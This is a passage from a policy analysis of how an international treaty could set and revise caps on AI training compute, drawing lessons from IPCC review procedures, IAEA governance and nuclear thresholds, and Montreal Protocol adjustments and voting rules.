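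Delegates' reliance on instructions from their governments also caused problems. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the timetable was not on the provisional agenda for the March 2026 session in Bangkok, so some delegates arrived without authority to negotiate on it, and some countries with little money sent nobody. Skea told Carbon Brief that the formal decisions there were "more to postpone the decision making" than to take decisions.

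### Line-by-line approval of a number

Delegates who disagree about a sentence can qualify it, delete it or make it vaguer, as they did in 2007 when they dropped the confidence level. They would have much less room to compromise on a compute threshold, because they could not make the figure vaguer. If scientists recommended lowering the cap from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, delegates could accept the new figure, bargain for a higher one or keep the old cap.

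A summary of the evidence would be easier to approve, but it might be useless. Suppose the scientists found that g was probably between 3 and 10. A government that wanted to avoid a cut might agree only to a sentence like "algorithmic efficiency continues to improve substantially", which is true but too vague to calculate a cap from.

The 2014 dispute suggests that delegates would fight hardest over the level of the cap. The income figures gave only a hint of which countries might have to do more, whereas a lower cap would immediately affect the few states whose companies train the largest models. Those states could block it under a consensus rule. Scientists could publish their estimate without government approval, as the United Nations' newer scientific panel on AI can do with its reports, but governments could then ignore it more easily.

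### Approving the method in advance

Governments could instead approve the method and let scientists do the calculation. The treaty's members might agree on which tests of ability to use, which models to compare, whether to count improvements made after the main training run, and how to turn the resulting g into a new cap. Independent scientists would apply the method every year. Their result would take effect automatically, within limits the members had set, such as a maximum cut of 90% in one year.

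The Panel already does something similar with its methodology reports, which explain how countries should calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists write the guidelines and governments accept them. Each country then uses them to calculate its own totals each year, without asking the Panel to approve the results. A compute body would need to give the calculation to independent scientists instead, because a state that hosted large developers would have a strong reason to report a low g.

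Governments may find a method easier to accept than a number because they don't yet know exactly how much the method will burden them. At the Lima session, they failed to settle the timetable but agreed on the outline of a new methodology report on removing carbon dioxide from the air and on capturing and storing it. As a compromise, they left some ocean-based methods out of the outline and sent those to a meeting of experts in 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*.

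A method for setting compute caps would attract similar bargaining, because governments could test each version on existing data. A state that wanted a high cap could argue for leaving out LLaMA 3.1, the model family that raised Ho and colleagues' estimate of g. Governments could predict each version's effect on the first cap fairly well, but not its effect on caps several years later. The treaty might therefore start with a negotiated cap and use the method only from the second year.

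The method would also go out of date. Export officials took about six years to replace the formula that overrated cheap processors, and AI developers change their techniques faster than that. If a breakthrough made the agreed tests misleading, scientists bound by the method would have to announce a cap they believed was wrong. The members could let them depart from the method's result within a range, say between half and twice that figure, if they published their reasons. A larger departure would need a vote. This would bring back some political risk, but only in unusual years.

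Advance approval would keep part of what makes the Panel's summaries persuasive, because a government that had accepted the method could not easily claim that foreign scientists had invented the result. It could still complain that it had never expected such a large cut, so the limit on yearly changes would probably be as hard to negotiate as the formula.

### A cycle of six or seven years

No version of the Panel's full procedure could keep up with AI. The seventh cycle began in 2023, and its synthesis report is due in late 2029. Even at the lowest published estimate of g, 1.6 a year, developers would get about 17 times as much from a fixed amount of compute after six years. If g is 3, they would get about 730 times as much. A developer who obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could then train a model that would have needed 7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, well above the 10^26 that the largest runs have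 probably passed.

Most of the six years goes into planning, writing and revising thousands of pages, and a review of one number would not need that work. But even the two main rounds of review together normally take sixteen weeks, and at a g of 6, developers could by then get about 1.7 times as much from the same compute.

The Panel's Technical Papers are a better model for a yearly update. Governments and experts comment on a draft for at least four weeks, and governments then get at least four more for a final review. The authors then finish the text in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board and can decide to record remaining disagreements in a footnote. Governments do not vote on the paper or approve it line by line. The papers may only use material from reports that the Panel has already accepted, so they cannot introduce new science. A compute body would have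 to relax that restriction to let its scientists use new data, while still holding them to the approved method.

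## The International Atomic Energy Agency: permanent staff and a governing board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna employs full-time staff who inspect nuclear sites all year, whereas the IPCC relies on unpaid authors who go back to their universities once they finish a report. The IAEA's staff answer to a board of 35 governments. Scher and colleagues modelled the two-member council in their draft treaty on that board.

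The Agency began work in 1957. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA staff check that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into bombs. To plan these checks, called safeguards, the staff use a technical threshold, the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For decades critics have called its values far too high, but the Agency has not changed them since adopting them in 1977.

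### Seats for the most advanced states

All member states meet once a year in the General Conference. The Board of Governors, whose members are delegates acting on their governments' instructions, meets several times a year and makes most of the policy decisions. The Director General runs the staff, called the Secretariat.

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of uranium, as members of the next Board. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state in that region. Designated states usually fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, under regional quotas.

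Governments argued about these seats before the Agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, reconstructs the dispute from the Agency's archives. An American draft of 1955 had 16 seats, with ten for the main contributors of technology and nuclear material and six for elected states. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, thought producers had a right to seats. Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be more advanced to prove it. The founders settled on 23 seats, and later amendments brought the total to 35.

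If a compute treaty reserved seats for the states that lead in AI, somebody would have to rank them. At the IAEA, the Board's sitting members do the ranking, and Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". An IAEA working group tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single factor would produce a good Board. In AI, ranking states by their data centres, AI companies or chip factories would produce three different lists.

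The first allocation of seats also tends to last. In 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 members, which two thirds of all member states must accept before it takes effect. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, and 120 were needed. About one state a year has accepted it since 2017, while new members have raised the number needed by more than one a year on average since 2007.

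The amendment also needs an agreed list that puts every country in a region. This is sensitive because a state outside all the regional groups cannot stand for election, and no group has to admit it. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join a group for three decades. It got into the Far East group only after it threatened to contest a seat that the Philippines expected to win in 2025. According to Mayhew, twelve states still have no group. An AI treaty could assign each country to a region when it joins and recalculate the reserved seats every few years, since the leading states in AI may change faster than those in nuclear power.

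### A vote on Iran

Each Board member has one vote. Decisions on the size of the budget require a two-thirds majority, while most others require a simple majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes.

On 10 June 2026, the Board voted on a demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors into its nuclear sites. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed it. Twenty-one members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and ten abstained, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. One member could not vote because it was behind on its payments to the Agency. Under other rules, the same votes could have led to a different result:

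| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 21 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the Board's rule) | 13 of 24 | Adopted |
| Two thirds of those voting | 16 of 24 | Adopted |
| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Adopted |
| Two thirds of all members (the rule in the OPCW's Council) | 24 of 35 | Fails |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails |

The Board could therefore act against the wishes of two major powers, even though fewer than two thirds of its members supported the resolution. But the resolution did not get inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, because Iran had refused access and the Board cannot force entry. Later in 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Russia and China can veto any sanctions there, so majority voting on the Board only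 delayed their chance to use a veto.

Governments may also accept a simple majority more readily at the IAEA than in a compute treaty. In the resolution, the board asked Iran to carry out duties it had already accepted, whereas a vote to lower a training cap would impose a new limit on every member.

### Who works for the Agency

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and can reappoint the same person. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute prohibits the Director General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and member states promise not to influence them.

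The same article makes competence and integrity the main test for hiring. A country's contributions to the Agency and the aim of recruiting from as many countries as possible come second. A compute treaty would need to keep this order. Under strict national quotas, the Secretariat might have to turn down a good statistician because her country had used up its share.

The Statute also requires the Agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Most specialists work on fixed-term contracts, normally for no more than seven years in total, although the Agency can make exceptions for people it badly needs. This turnover brings in people with recent knowledge, but the Agency loses experienced staff. An AI secretariat might want to give researchers even shorter contracts, because their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and give longer ones to the people who keep the records and know how earlier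 staff made their estimates.

The inspectorate is small for its job. In 1994 about 200 inspectors covered some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. There are now somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine. New inspectors usually have a technical degree or experience in the nuclear industry. They then spend several months on an introductory course, practising how to measure nuclear material, check a plant's records of it and apply seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

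Governments also lend the Agency specialists, whom it calls cost-free experts, for work that its own budget cannot cover, especially developing new equipment. While they are in Vienna, these experts are supposed to work for the Agency alone, but their governments pay their salaries and may employ them again afterwards.

An AI secretariat would probably depend even more on such loans, because AI companies pay far more than international organisations do. Only a few governments employ people who could estimate algorithmic efficiency. If most of the lent experts came from the United States and Britain, China would have reason to distrust their figure for g. The treaty could limit each country's share of these experts and let only the Secretariat's own employees recommend a cap.

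### Refusing an inspector and guarding secrets

An IAEA inspector cannot work in a country without that country's consent. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Director General sends the government each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to answer. It can refuse without giving a reason or withdraw its consent later, and the Agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. A newer agreement, the Additional Protocol, speeds this up by treating three months of silence as consent.

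States defend this right as a protection against spies, but they can also use it to remove inspectors who know too much about their programme. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said they made up about a third of the core group working in Iran.

Losing an inspector to a government's refusal could be worse in AI, where perhaps only a few inspectors could recognise an undeclared training method from a data centre's records. A treaty could limit each government to a fixed number of refusals a year and let inspectors already in post finish their work.

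In return for access, the Agency promises that its staff will not reveal industrial or other confidential information. The standard agreement also prevents the Agency from giving inspection data to other governments, except for specific details that the Board needs. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to share everything with the US and Chinese governments. A developer in another country might then see inspectors as a way for its secrets to reach foreign competitors.

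Inspectors can sometimes do their job without learning much about the technology they inspect. In the early 1980s, Australia, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on a method for inspecting plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, whose design is a commercial secret. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at unexpected times, under procedures that protect the design (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

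The AI body's staff could count the FLOP in a training run on similar terms. They could also estimate g after the fact from compute totals and test scores, without reading a company's code. But they would have to understand a new method to warn the treaty's members that it was about to make the cap too loose, and the method is what the company would least want to show them.

### How eight kilograms became the threshold

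The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines the significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for material lost during manufacture. Staff use these amounts to judge how large a diversion their inspections should be able to catch. The amounts are not legal limits, because a country that has renounced nuclear weapons may not divert any material to make one.

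The Agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of a significant quantity. Where it has not yet ruled out secret nuclear activities, the goal is one month for material ready for use in a weapon, three months for material still in spent fuel, and one year for material that would first need enrichment. Cochran adds that inspections are less frequent than these goals imply, because money is short and member states resist more visits.

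The standard safeguards agreement uses the phrase "significant quantities" without giving any figures. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside specialists whom the Director General appoints, proposed figures in 1977 after several years of discussion. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The Agency accepted them on that basis, and governments did not have to amend or ratify anything.

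### The argument for one kilogram

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In August 1994, shortly after German police seized smuggled nuclear material, they asked the Agency to cut its main thresholds about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) gives their full argument.

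Cochran and Paine mainly objected that the Agency assumed an early, wasteful bomb design. American designers had learned to use much less material by the early 1950s, and enough had since become public for other countries to do the same. The Agency treated the more efficient designs as special cases, open only to states that already had nuclear weapons. Cochran and Paine thought that was unrealistic for countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany. They also wanted the threshold well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a government could take a little from each of several sites.

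They used an imaginary fuel factory to show how much the threshold mattered. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in its equipment, and the operator can measure that amount only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. With a threshold of 8 kg, inspectors would have no strong reason to stop the plant and clean it out until about the fifth year, when the uncertainty reached 7.5 kg. They would have to do it in the first year if the threshold were 1 kg.

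### The Agency's replies

In the Agency's first public answer, its spokesman, David Kyd, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." The Agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and he thought stricter thresholds could easily double that.

Three weeks later, a deputy director general, Bruno Pellaud, sent a more careful reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the Agency had reviewed the values repeatedly since they were first worked out and, after considering the physics, the spread of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, had never found enough reason to change them. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of catching a diversion smaller than 8 kg, and that the chance rises with the amount.

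Pellaud's second point answers part of the criticism, but his first, about cost, raises a difficulty. It is reasonable to consider cost when planning inspections, but the official definition presents the significant quantity as an estimate of what a bomb-maker might need, which does not depend on the Agency's budget. A government that read only the definition could easily mistake 8 kg for a purely technical finding.

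Outside specialists disagreed too. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government on nuclear weapons, wanted the plutonium threshold lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory, opposed a new standard because he doubted that terrorists could make a weapon with so little. His objection was weaker against stricter inspections of governments, which have far more expertise than terrorists. An executive at a nuclear fuel company accused the campaigners of trying to shut down plutonium recycling, and Cochran did say that the world would be better off without commercial use of such material. Cochran's wider aims help explain why the industry fought his estimate, though they do not make it wrong.

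### Still eight kilograms

The thresholds are the same today. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that halving the plutonium threshold to 4 kg, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often. He calls any change politically charged because the Agency is chronically short of money. When an American research group called the thresholds "dangerously obsolete" in 2021, an Agency spokesman replied that inspectors could now detect diversions smaller than a significant quantity, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*. The group's director, Henry Sokolski, objected that this ability depended partly on powers in the Additional Protocol, which Iran had not ratified.

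The staff kept the number but changed much of how they inspect. After the Agency discovered secret nuclear work in some countries in the early 1990s, it began to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of counting material only at declared sites. Staff now write a separate plan for each country, using six factors that include its technical abilities and past cooperation. Inspectors also collect dust from surfaces because it can reveal undeclared enrichment at a plant.

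This may have been a better use of limited money than an eightfold cut in the thresholds. Iraq, the most serious known case at the time, had hidden its bomb programme mostly at undeclared sites, where a stricter count of declared plutonium would have made little difference. But outsiders have found it harder to judge the results. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017) complained that the Agency's yearly safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their goals for quantity and timing. A secretariat that keeps an old threshold and claims to do better in practice should at least publish evidence for that claim.

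### Who had the power to change it

The Agency's significant quantity values have lasted for almost fifty years, even though they were formally easy to revise. They were provisional, outside specialists had proposed them, and the Agency could have adopted new ones without amending a treaty.

Kyd's explanation, that the members set the benchmarks, fits this record better than the formal procedure does. A lower threshold would have meant higher contributions from the governments that fund inspections, more visits for those that host them, and new equipment for the nuclear industry. The Director General needed the goodwill of all three. The advisory group could recommend a change but could not fund one. The Board never had to vote against a lower figure, so no government had to defend the old one in public.

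A compute cap would create much the same incentives. Each reduction would require more inspections, so staff with a fixed budget would be tempted to recommend a cap they could afford to police. They would also have far less time to correct a mistake. A gap as large as the factor of eight that Cochran and Paine complained about would develop in about 14 months if g were 6, and in under two years if g were 3.

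One safeguard would be to make the staff publish two figures each year: the cap that the evidence supports, regardless of cost, and the lowest cap they could enforce with their current budget. If the first were 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the second 5 × 10^23, the members would see that their funding allowed only a cap 2.5 times higher than the evidence supports, and a government that preferred the higher cap would have to say why. The outside advisers could publish their own opinion of the first figure, which would make it harder for a Director General to adjust it quietly.

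### Budgets and the limits of independence

Permanent staff would still help a compute treaty a great deal. They would already have last year's data and methods, and they would not need to recruit authors or negotiate an outline before each review. They could hold confidential records that rival companies would never show each other. When a new training method appeared, they could begin testing its effect on g the same week.

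These strengths depend on access and money, which governments control. In June 2025, the Agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety during the military attacks (IAEA, 2025). A year later, it still could not verify what had happened to Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. Grossi could warn how many bombs the stockpile might supply, but his estimate relied on a quantity his staff could no longer check. If an AI body's staff were shut out of one large data centre, they would likewise be unable to check part of their figures.

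The Board held the Agency's regular budget roughly level, after inflation, from the mid-1980s until 2003, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew. The United States pays about a quarter of that budget, so a late American payment can disrupt the Agency's work.

The voting rules add to the problem. If all 35 members vote, 18 can pass a resolution that gives the inspectors more work, but setting the budget takes 24. Twelve members can therefore block an increase, and the states designated for their advanced technology usually hold 13 seats, enough to block one on their own. An AI board with the same rules could lower a cap by a simple majority and then fail to approve the money to enforce it. The treaty could avoid this by having members adopt each new cap and its enforcement budget in a single vote. It could also charge developers a fee for each large training run, as long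 as the money went into a common fund and rejecting a run did not reduce the staff's budget.

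## The Montreal Protocol: lowering caps by majority vote

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays. Its parties have revised their limits at seven meetings since 1990, usually to make them stricter, whereas the IAEA has not changed its nuclear thresholds since 1977. The protocol's 198 parties have phased out around 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

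The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption from mid-1998. The parties decided in 1990 to end consumption by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996, without any country having to ratify either decision.

### Amendments and adjustments

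The parties need an amendment to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. But they can change the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers through an adjustment under Article 2, paragraph 9, which binds every party.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how slow the first route can be. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but strongly warm the climate. It took effect in January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). The other 24 still had no obligation to cut HFCs.

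In a compute treaty, lowering a cap from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment. A new limit on the compute that models use to answer questions would probably be an amendment, because the original cap covered only training. The founders would therefore largely determine the review body's power when they defined what the treaty covered.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten a member country's main obligations without its consent. Nearly every country has accepted this, though some governments would probably resist it in a compute treaty. A party that dislikes an adjustment can leave with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, but it would then lose access to much of the trade in the controlled chemicals, because the parties restrict that trade with non-parties.

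### From an assessment to a binding limit

An adjustment begins with panels of experts, who at least every four years assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of damage to it, and the available technology and its costs. The secretariat must send any proposal based on these assessments to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to make "every effort" to reach consensus at the meeting. If they fail, they can, as a last resort, adopt the proposal by two thirds of the parties present and voting, provided it also has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the others. The decision takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, unless the parties choose another date.

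Even an undisputed change therefore normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, plus the time the experts need. Negotiators could shorten both six-month periods for AI, but governments would then have less time to consult their own specialists and companies.

### Changing 3.1 to 2.8

In 1992 the parties limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which manufacturers were using as less harmful replacements for CFCs. Each developed country received a yearly cap based on its consumption in 1989:

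cap = 3.1% of its CFC consumption + all of its HCFC consumption

The parties measured consumption in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. In Vienna in December 1995, they replaced "three point one" with "two point eight", according to the United Nations Environment Programme Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

Suppose a country consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 1989. Its cap fell from 3,100 + 1,000 = 4,100 tonnes to 2,800 + 1,000 = 3,800, a cut of about 7%. For a country that had used no HCFCs in 1989, the cut was nearly 10%. The later limits were percentages of the same cap, so they fell too. For example, the limit from 2010 was 35% of the cap under the schedule at the time, so it fell from 1,435 to 1,330 tonnes for the first country.

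The parties also reduced the damage factor they used to count methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. This did not let farmers use more of it, because each country's limit was a percentage of its own 1991 consumption, which officials could recalculate with the new factor. A review body for AI would need similar authority to change how it counts operations and adjust the cap to match. Otherwise, a more accurate count could loosen the cap by accident.

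The parties had also agreed in Vienna to phase out methyl bromide by 2010. Two years later, they adopted a faster schedule. The table gives the limits for developed countries as a percentage of their 1991 consumption.

| Year | Limits agreed in 1995 | Limits agreed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 100% | 75% |
| 2001 | 75% | 50% |
| 2003 | 75% | 30% |
| 2005 | 50% | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

Between 1999 and 2009, the old schedule would have allowed each country a total of 7.5 times its 1991 consumption. The new one allowed 3.1 times, a cut of almost 60%. If the parties had failed to agree in 1997, the old schedule would still have lowered the limit to zero by 2010. A schedule of falling compute caps would protect against deadlock in the same way.

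The parties could exempt critical uses from the methyl bromide schedule, which never applied to fumigating goods for quarantine or before shipment. In 2026, the Protocol's methyl bromide experts reported that the amount in the atmosphere had stopped falling because those uses continued, even though effective alternatives existed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also exempts some training runs, which could weaken a compute cap in the same way.

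### From votes by consumption to votes by group

Under the original 1987 rule, the two thirds in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few countries that together used more than half could therefore block any adjustment, however many others wanted it. Industrial countries used most of the world's CFCs at the time, so the rule mainly protected them.

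At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties deleted that condition and required the two separate majorities instead. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) gives no reasons for the change, but developing countries gained the most. They used little of the chemicals, so under the old rule their votes carried little weight in decisions that could limit their own industries. They also had bargaining power, because the treaty could fail if large countries such as China and India stayed out and built up CFC production. Both joined within about two years of the London meeting, which also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

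The new rule also protects developed countries. The parties now include roughly 150 developing countries and 50 developed ones. If every party voted, a proposal would need 132 votes, which developing countries could supply on their own. But because the rule also requires a separate majority among developed countries, about 25 of them can block a proposal. The United States could not do this alone, but the 27 members of the European Union could if they voted together.

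With these numbers, requiring a separate majority among developing countries adds little. Sixty-seven votes against a proposal are enough to deny it a two-thirds majority, and fewer than half of the developing countries could cast them. The requirement mattered more in 1990, when far fewer developing countries had joined.

Because the old rule was based on current consumption, it would also have shifted power to the countries that still used CFCs as others phased them out. Developed countries stopped most CFC consumption in 1996, while developing countries had longer to comply and had the most to lose from a faster phase-out. Weighting votes by AI compute could have a similar effect if some states cut back before others.

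A double majority requires a clear rule for deciding which group each country belongs to. The London Amendment treated a country as developing, and so let it delay compliance, if it used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person. An AI treaty that divided states into hosts of large data centres and everyone else would need a similar test and have to reapply it as countries built more data centres.

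### No votes so far

The parties have passed every adjustment by consensus, including the most recent one, in 2018. In July 2026 they faced a possible vote on a different matter, which "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

That dispute was over a seat on the committee that reviews compliance with the treaty. The eastern European group could not agree on a candidate in November 2025, so the parties called a special meeting for the following July. The meeting began almost an hour late while delegates kept talking. The group then nominated Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan set aside its candidacy, and the parties approved the new members by acclamation. A fixed date and the possibility of a vote seem to have helped the group agree, as they did in the novichok dispute.

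It is harder to know how much the voting rule contributed to the adjustments. Reluctant governments may have compromised because they expected to lose a vote, or most governments may have wanted the cuts anyway. The record also contains no evidence that a powerful country would obey an adjustment after losing a vote, which is what the designers of a compute treaty would most need to know.

Seeking consensus can weaken a decision even when the parties could vote. In November 2025, the parties discussed a gap of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes between two estimates of emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. One estimate was based on countries' reports and the other on atmospheric measurements. One delegation wanted the experts to look more closely at eastern China, where the discrepancy had begun around 2015. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025),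 others objected to naming a region, and the final request left it out. The parties still asked for more analysis, but the experts' task was vaguer.

### The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on how fast countries can stop using a chemical. It has 19 members and five committees, which cover fire suppression, foams, refrigeration, methyl bromide, and medical uses and other chemicals. More than 150 experts serve as volunteers on the Panel and its committees. Separate panels assess the science of the ozone layer and the environmental effects of its loss.

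Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them. In November 2025, for example, it reappointed three committee co-chairs for four years and a fourth for two. Each committee's co-chairs choose its other members in consultation with governments. Under the Panel's terms of reference, members serve in a personal capacity.

Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals or their replacements. They know which replacements work, what they cost and how quickly a factory can change over, and governments would struggle to get that information elsewhere. To limit bias, members must disclose their financial interests and the source of their funding, and should stay out of work in which they have a serious conflict of interest. Even so, in 2025 Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the TEAP task force that estimates how much money developing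 countries will need.

Industry experts would be less able to correct each other's bias on an AI panel than in the ozone talks. In the ozone talks, a company that sold a replacement could gain from a faster phase-out, while a company that depended on the old chemical could gain from delay, so their employees could check each other's claims. AI developers would mostly share an interest in a higher cap, so experts from several rival companies might all lean towards a low estimate of g.

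Governments have also disagreed about TEAP's structure. They have discussed it since at least 2010, and in 2023 they asked the Panel for options. The main proposal would split the medical and chemicals committee, whose 40 members already work in two subcommittees. The United Kingdom and the European Union supported a split at the July 2026 meeting, but others preferred to formalise the subcommittees. Australia did not want senior experts to serve on the Panel and a committee at the same time. Senegal asked for more experts from Africa, and Saudi Arabia wanted hot countries, where some cooling technologies work less well, to be represented. The parties postponed the decision in 2025 and had not made it by the end of the July 2026 meeting.

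TEAP admitted that asking the committees whether they needed restructuring might have produced biased answers. An AI treaty could avoid this bias by having outsiders review its scientific panel every few years.

The Panel also depends heavily on volunteers. It meets online at least once a month and in person three times a year, and some committee leaders meet as often as weekly. The secretariat pays travel costs for experts from developing countries but only occasionally for others. Many members have served for over a decade and may soon leave. A yearly estimate of g would need more reliable staffing.

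### Substitutes that do less harm

The Protocol succeeded partly because companies could switch from the banned chemicals to less damaging replacements and keep selling refrigerators and air conditioners. These replacements were becoming available, which is partly why the London meeting and later ones could adopt earlier deadlines.

Where no substitute exists, countries have moved much more slowly. Aircraft engines and cargo holds still rely on a fire-suppressing gas called halon 1301, which developed countries stopped producing for most purposes in 1994. Airlines use recycled stocks, which TEAP's experts expect to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years.

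AI developers have substitutes for large training runs, and some would help a treaty. A hospital, for example, might use a small model that reads X-rays instead of a general-purpose model. But while successful replacements for CFCs reduced the harm, the most obvious substitute for compute is a better algorithm, which could give developers the same dangerous ability below the cap.

An unchanged CFC limit also keeps its effect, unlike an unchanged compute cap, because a tonne of CFCs emitted next year will do as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne emitted today.

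### Paying countries to comply

The fund created in London pays the extra costs developing countries face in following the limits. The parties first agree on which costs qualify, such as replacing factory equipment. The London Amendment states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" this help and the transfer of technology. If the help falls short, a country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations. The other parties may not then start a compliance case against it until they have met to decide what to do.

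An adjustment binds every party in law, but poorer countries have a recognised excuse if richer ones do not pay. This probably made binding majority decisions easier to accept. It also makes the fund's budget important, and governments do not always follow expert advice when setting it. In May 2026, TEAP estimated that the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. Donors argued that earlier estimates had been too high and had left money unspent. VietnamPlus reported that the parties agreed on $695 million in Kigali that November, a little over half of the lower estimate.

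A compute treaty could pay for inspections, secure data centres and access to approved models in poorer countries. Compensating a country for a model it never trained would be much harder, because nobody can reliably calculate what the model would have earned, whereas an official can compare the cost of two refrigerator factories. The largest losses would also fall on rich states and companies, which would hardly qualify for help from a development fund.

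Developing countries received money, and the London Amendment also let them delay compliance with the limits by ten years. An AI treaty could not safely offer the same delay. Even if g were only 3, after ten years developers would get about 59,000 times as much from the same compute, and companies could move their training to countries that were still exempt.

### When producers want the limit

The main CFC producers resisted controls in the 1970s and early 1980s but later changed position. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, backed an international limit in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then, scientists had strong evidence of damage, and the company was developing replacements. A global phase-out would create a market for these replacements and prevent foreign competitors from undercutting them with cheap CFCs.

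AI companies have some of the same motives. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for common limits or a slower pace, and a company that fears an accident may accept a slowdown if its rivals must slow down too. But a cap that held AI systems' ability constant would let weaker developers catch up with the leading companies, which would have no equivalent of DuPont's replacement chemicals to sell. The leading companies' support might fade after the first few reductions, even if they had wanted the original cap.

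Ozone regulators can also rely on scientists to detect unreported emissions by sampling the air, as they did with HFC-23, without needing permission to enter a factory. Tracing the source requires monitoring stations close enough to it, which several regions still lack. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records, electricity use and access to data centres. A government that lost a vote on a new compute cap would therefore find it easier to ignore the result without anyone noticing.

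## The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions: similar expert committees, different voting rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never voted on a limit, but the parties to the Stockholm Convention, another chemicals treaty, have. In May 2015 they voted over India's objections to ban most uses of pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty, India could have blocked such a decision on its own.

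The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, travel long distances and build up in people and animals. Its 186 parties agree to eliminate or restrict the chemicals on its lists. The Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties and covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Each government decides whether to accept imports of the chemicals on the convention's list, which it does not ban, and exporting countries must respect that decision. This procedure is called prior informed consent.

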